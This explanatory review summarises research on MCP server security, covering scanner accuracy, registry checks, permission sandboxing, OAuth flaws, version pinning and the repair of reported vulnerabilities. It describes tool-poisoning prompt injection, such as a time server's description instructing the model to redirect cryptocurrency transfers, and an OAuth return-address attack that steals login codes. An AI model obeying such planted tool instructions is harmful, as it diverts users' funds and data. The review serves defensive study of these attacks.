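Hasan and colleagues advise developers to run a code scanner and a secret detector, such as GitLeaks, automatically on every change and to have a colleague review it. They also recommend storing credentials in settings that the program reads when it starts, rather than in the source code. They advise users to audit any third-party server before installing it, using at least SonarQube and mcp-scan until better tools exist.

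The most demanding advice is for registries. Hasan and colleagues want them to require a submission checklist and a list of permissions, scan each server before listing it, keep monitoring it and remove it if it proves unsafe. In mid-2025 the registry Glama reviewed servers by hand in an isolated virtual machine and scanned their Python and npm libraries, while Smithery analysed code automatically and proposed small fixes. Hasan and colleagues say such checks miss leaked credentials and poisoned tool descriptions.

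Finally, researchers should build better scanners and add MCP-specific flaws to standard lists such as CWE. The case for adding them is strongest for tool poisoning. Hasan and colleagues say that credential exposure is also largely absent from these lists, but they classify the leaked keys under an existing entry for hard-coded credentials, CWE-798.

Hasan and colleagues kept this emphasis in the April 2026 revision, and in its abstract they now call for automated scanning in registries. They measured problems but did not test these remedies, so evidence on whether the advice works comes from other studies.

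### Scanning

In the largest test of scanners so far, on the MCPZoo collection, Chen and colleagues found that existing scanners gave inconsistent results and reported 96.89% of servers as risky. The researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were real. A server can have several alerts, so the share of servers with a real problem could still be more than half. But labeling nearly every server "risky" gives users little help in choosing one. Even if the scanners caught every unsafe server, the label would raise the probability that a particular server was unsafe by a factor of only 1/0.9689, or about 1.03.

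Scanners for a related product give similarly inconsistent results. *After the Party* (2026) compares three scanners on 61,990 "skills", add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but only 446 were flagged by all three.

AI reviewers can reduce the number of alerts, though not always reliably. In *Hunt Them All*, the security company Trend Micro used an agent based on Google's Gemini to search the code of about 19,000 MCP servers, and the agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model removed obvious hallucinations, which left just over 15,000. Trend Micro then gave a random 2,287 of these to an agent based on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438, or 19%. At that rate, about 2,900 of the 15,000 would remain. The last agent may have discarded real flaws, and Trend Micro still had to review the 438 by hand.

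Scanners also miss threats, as *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) showed with servers built to be malicious. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's mcp-scanner offline with its built-in text-matching rules. The scanner flagged 15.9% of sessions in which someone had tampered with a server and 16.3% of harmless ones, so its alerts did not help to tell the two apart. It had access only to the list of tools, so it missed reworded instructions and changes to the server's code.

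A scan can still help narrow a large collection of servers. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of unsafe file access, used static analysis as a first screen and flagged 2,818 of 4,292 servers. The researchers then ran selected candidates in a sandbox to see which problems were real.

Testing every alert this way takes longer, but a registry could still do it. Sun and colleagues' scanner, which attacks a running copy of a server to confirm each flaw, took an average of 926 seconds per server. At that speed, scanning the 21,643 servers in the official registry would take about 232 days on one machine, or a little over two days on 100 machines. However, the scanner covers only a few types of flaw, and many registry entries have no code to run.

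Developers can also treat alerts differently depending on how often each type is right. Kraishan suggests letting a scanner automatically block a code change for alert types with high precision, such as dependencies with no fixed version. Alerts for command injection, most of which were false, should first go to a tool that traces how the program uses the data.

Leaked keys need quick action even though many alerts for them are false. The owner has to cancel a leaked key, not just delete it from the current code, because GitHub keeps earlier versions. Kraishan found a few keys that appeared to be live and reported them to GitHub and to the companies that had issued them.

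### Popular and official servers

Users who cannot read code may choose a server with many GitHub stars instead. Kraishan tested whether such servers are less likely to have a high-severity alert, using a statistical model that compares servers of similar size and age. The odds of an alert were 22% lower for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in stars (an odds ratio of 0.78 per unit of log stars). A server with 1,000 stars had about a fifth of the odds of an otherwise similar server with none.

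Popular servers tend to have more code, though, and the odds nearly doubled with each 2.7-fold increase in the number of files. Without the adjustment for size and age, stars had almost no correlation with the number of alerts (0.008, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The unadjusted figure is more relevant to someone choosing a server, because a server with more stars usually has more code too.

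Only the most popular tenth of servers stood out, with 7.5% having high-severity alerts, compared with 11.1% overall. Kraishan also reports a peak of 18.6% in the second-lowest tenth and suggests that these servers are visible enough to attract users but not reviewers. That explanation is unlikely, because half of the scanned servers have no stars, so the second-lowest tenth is no more popular than the tenths on either side.

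Support for SSE, a connection method the protocol has replaced, was a better warning sign. Among servers that still offered it, 44.2% had a high-severity alert, compared with 12.3% of those using its successor. Kraishan suggests that SSE is a sign of older, less maintained code.

An official source offers some reassurance but doesn't guarantee that a server is secure, since Anthropic's own Git server had critical flaws. A listing in the official registry offers even less reassurance, because anyone can publish there.

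### Limiting permissions

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code of 2,562 servers for functions that use a computer's resources. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%) and file functions in 613 (24%). They describe these as threats, but many servers need such access to work, so the figures are better evidence of how much damage a compromised server could do.

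Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers use riskier functions, because those with 0–10 stars account for 1,837 of the "API calls" they counted. Their own numbers suggest the opposite. The totals for all star ranges add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so the table apparently counts servers and not calls. Dividing by the number of servers in each range shows that file and system access became more common with popularity:

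| GitHub stars | Servers | Network access | System access | File access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 58.7% | 45.4% | 20.0% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 47.6% | 47.2% | 24.2% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47.0% | 68.3% | 52.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 57 | 73.7% | 93.0% | 66.7% |

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) propose giving each server only the access it needs. A manifest file lists the types of access a server requires. The user then approves specific folders, web addresses and settings, much as a phone user approves an app's access to the camera. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no permissions, and opens only what the user approved. The server's code does not need to change.

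The researchers tested AgentBound by running malicious servers in it, including four from a public dataset and ten from a security challenge. AgentBound blocked nine attacks. For example, a fake Google Maps server could not send data to the attacker's address because the container allowed connections only to Google's addresses. AgentBound added a few hundred milliseconds at startup and an average of 0.6 milliseconds or less to each operation afterwards.

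The attacks that succeeded stayed within the servers' permissions. AgentBound could not block an attack on one server's database flaw without also cutting off the database the server needed. Another server only told the time, but its tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. Restricting the time server did not help, because the other server had permission to make transfers. AgentBound can therefore limit the harm from a poisoned description but cannot stop the model from following it.

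The protection also depends on accurate manifests. Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers for review. Developers did not reply to 74% of the requests. The reported accuracy of 80.9% appears to be based on 17 acceptances out of 21 verdicts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 92%.

In a separate check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 decisions (96.5%) about whether a server needed a type of access. Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions that the model had left out, which could stop a server from working but would not expose the user to more risk. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests for the malicious servers, whereas an ordinary user might approve more access than a server needs.

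### Authentication

Authentication, which limits who can use a server, matters most for remote servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers and tested how each one handled access. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) required no login or key, 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed key or token, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve access to an account without sharing the password.

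Padilla reports that 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. Many of these used fixed keys or tokens, so it is misleading that Padilla at one point calls them "unauthenticated servers". In one run, 106 of 464 servers (22.8%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Some fixed tokens were empty or predictable, so the share with no effective protection was probably higher.

A missing login is not always dangerous. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues randomly selected and examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one, intended for a company's internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

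Adding OAuth doesn't solve the problem if the developer sets it up badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and confirmed at least one flaw in every one. The most common flaw, in 114 servers, was letting anyone register an application with any return address, which is where the server sends a one-time code after the user approves a login. An attacker could register an application with their own address, send the victim a genuine login link and receive the code that gives access to the victim's account.

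The 100% rate applies only to the OAuth servers the researchers could test. They limited testing to servers that let applications register automatically, the feature behind the most common flaw, and could not test many of those.

In 81 of the servers, an application could also skip or weaken PKCE, a check that ties the one-time code to the application that started the login. Zhou and colleagues recommend making PKCE compulsory, which would make a stolen code useless to an attacker who had not started the login. It would not stop the attack that uses a registered return address, because the attacker starts that login and can pass the check, so servers also need to restrict return addresses, as the researchers recommend. The November 2025 version of the protocol already makes a safer way to identify applications the preferred option but keeps automatic registration as a fallback.

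Padilla and Kraishan both put much of the blame on default settings. Padilla wants the official software kits to require OAuth for network servers unless the developer switches it off, and registries to show whether a server has a login. Kraishan adds that a new server should accept connections only from its own computer until the developer decides otherwise. Neither tested these changes, but the changes would protect new servers even when a developer never thinks about security. Servers already running would still need an update.

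### Pinning versions and recording tool definitions

Users learn little about later versions from a check at installation. Kraishan therefore proposes that the official registry record each server's tool definitions for every version and publish a machine-readable list of changes. Users would have to consent again if a server moved to another host. Until the registry does this, an MCP client could store the host address and a digital fingerprint of the server's package at first use, and warn the user if either changes.

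Warnings about changed hosts should be rare enough for people to read, since only 4.2% of servers with several versions had changed hosts. Warnings about every edited tool description would be much more frequent, and users might start approving them without reading them. Comparing versions also assumes the first version was safe. The client cannot see a remote server's code, so it can compare only the address and the tool descriptions.

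Pinning a server to one version does not pin its libraries. The developer also has to pin each library, including those that other libraries load, and then update the pinned versions whenever a security fix appears.

The official registry had not adopted Kraishan's main proposal by August 2026, when none of its 72,606 version records contained tool definitions. Kraishan also says the MCP ecosystem largely lacks digital signatures, proof of a package's origin and automated malware review, more than a year after Hasan and colleagues called for scanning in registries. According to the AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, MCP's maintainers do not expect the protocol to solve every security problem by itself, and see registries, gateways and identity controls as layers around it.

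### Repairing reported flaws

Padilla filed 68 security advisories, 19 of which were public at the time of the paper. Some developers released a fix within 24 hours, others did not respond for weeks, and some had abandoned their projects. Many had no security contact. Nine of the 41 servers with critical ratings disappeared within three days, but a server that goes offline may return at another address with the same flaw.

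*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 servers and also found the response generally slow and inadequate. In 81% of cases, the server passed untrusted input to a sensitive operation, as in command injection. Fixes often required substantial code changes and were not always complete. For example, after a researcher reported that the document converter Markdownify could fetch internal addresses, a contributor added a filter, but a user pointed out ways around it.

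Shi and colleagues propose SpellSmith, a faster remedy that doesn't change the code. It adds safety instructions to a tool's description, such as which inputs to refuse, and has the model review its planned call before making it. Only 7% of the 1,856 tools they examined had a description that mentioned security. In a test with 792 malicious prompts, the attack success rate was 0.13%, or about one prompt.

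SpellSmith protects a server only when attackers have to go through a well-behaved model. The flaw is still in the code, so anyone who can contact an open server directly can exploit it. SpellSmith also assumes that the server's author is honest, so it does not defend against tool poisoning. It could even make poisoning harder to detect, because it fills harmless descriptions with the kind of commands that scanners search for.
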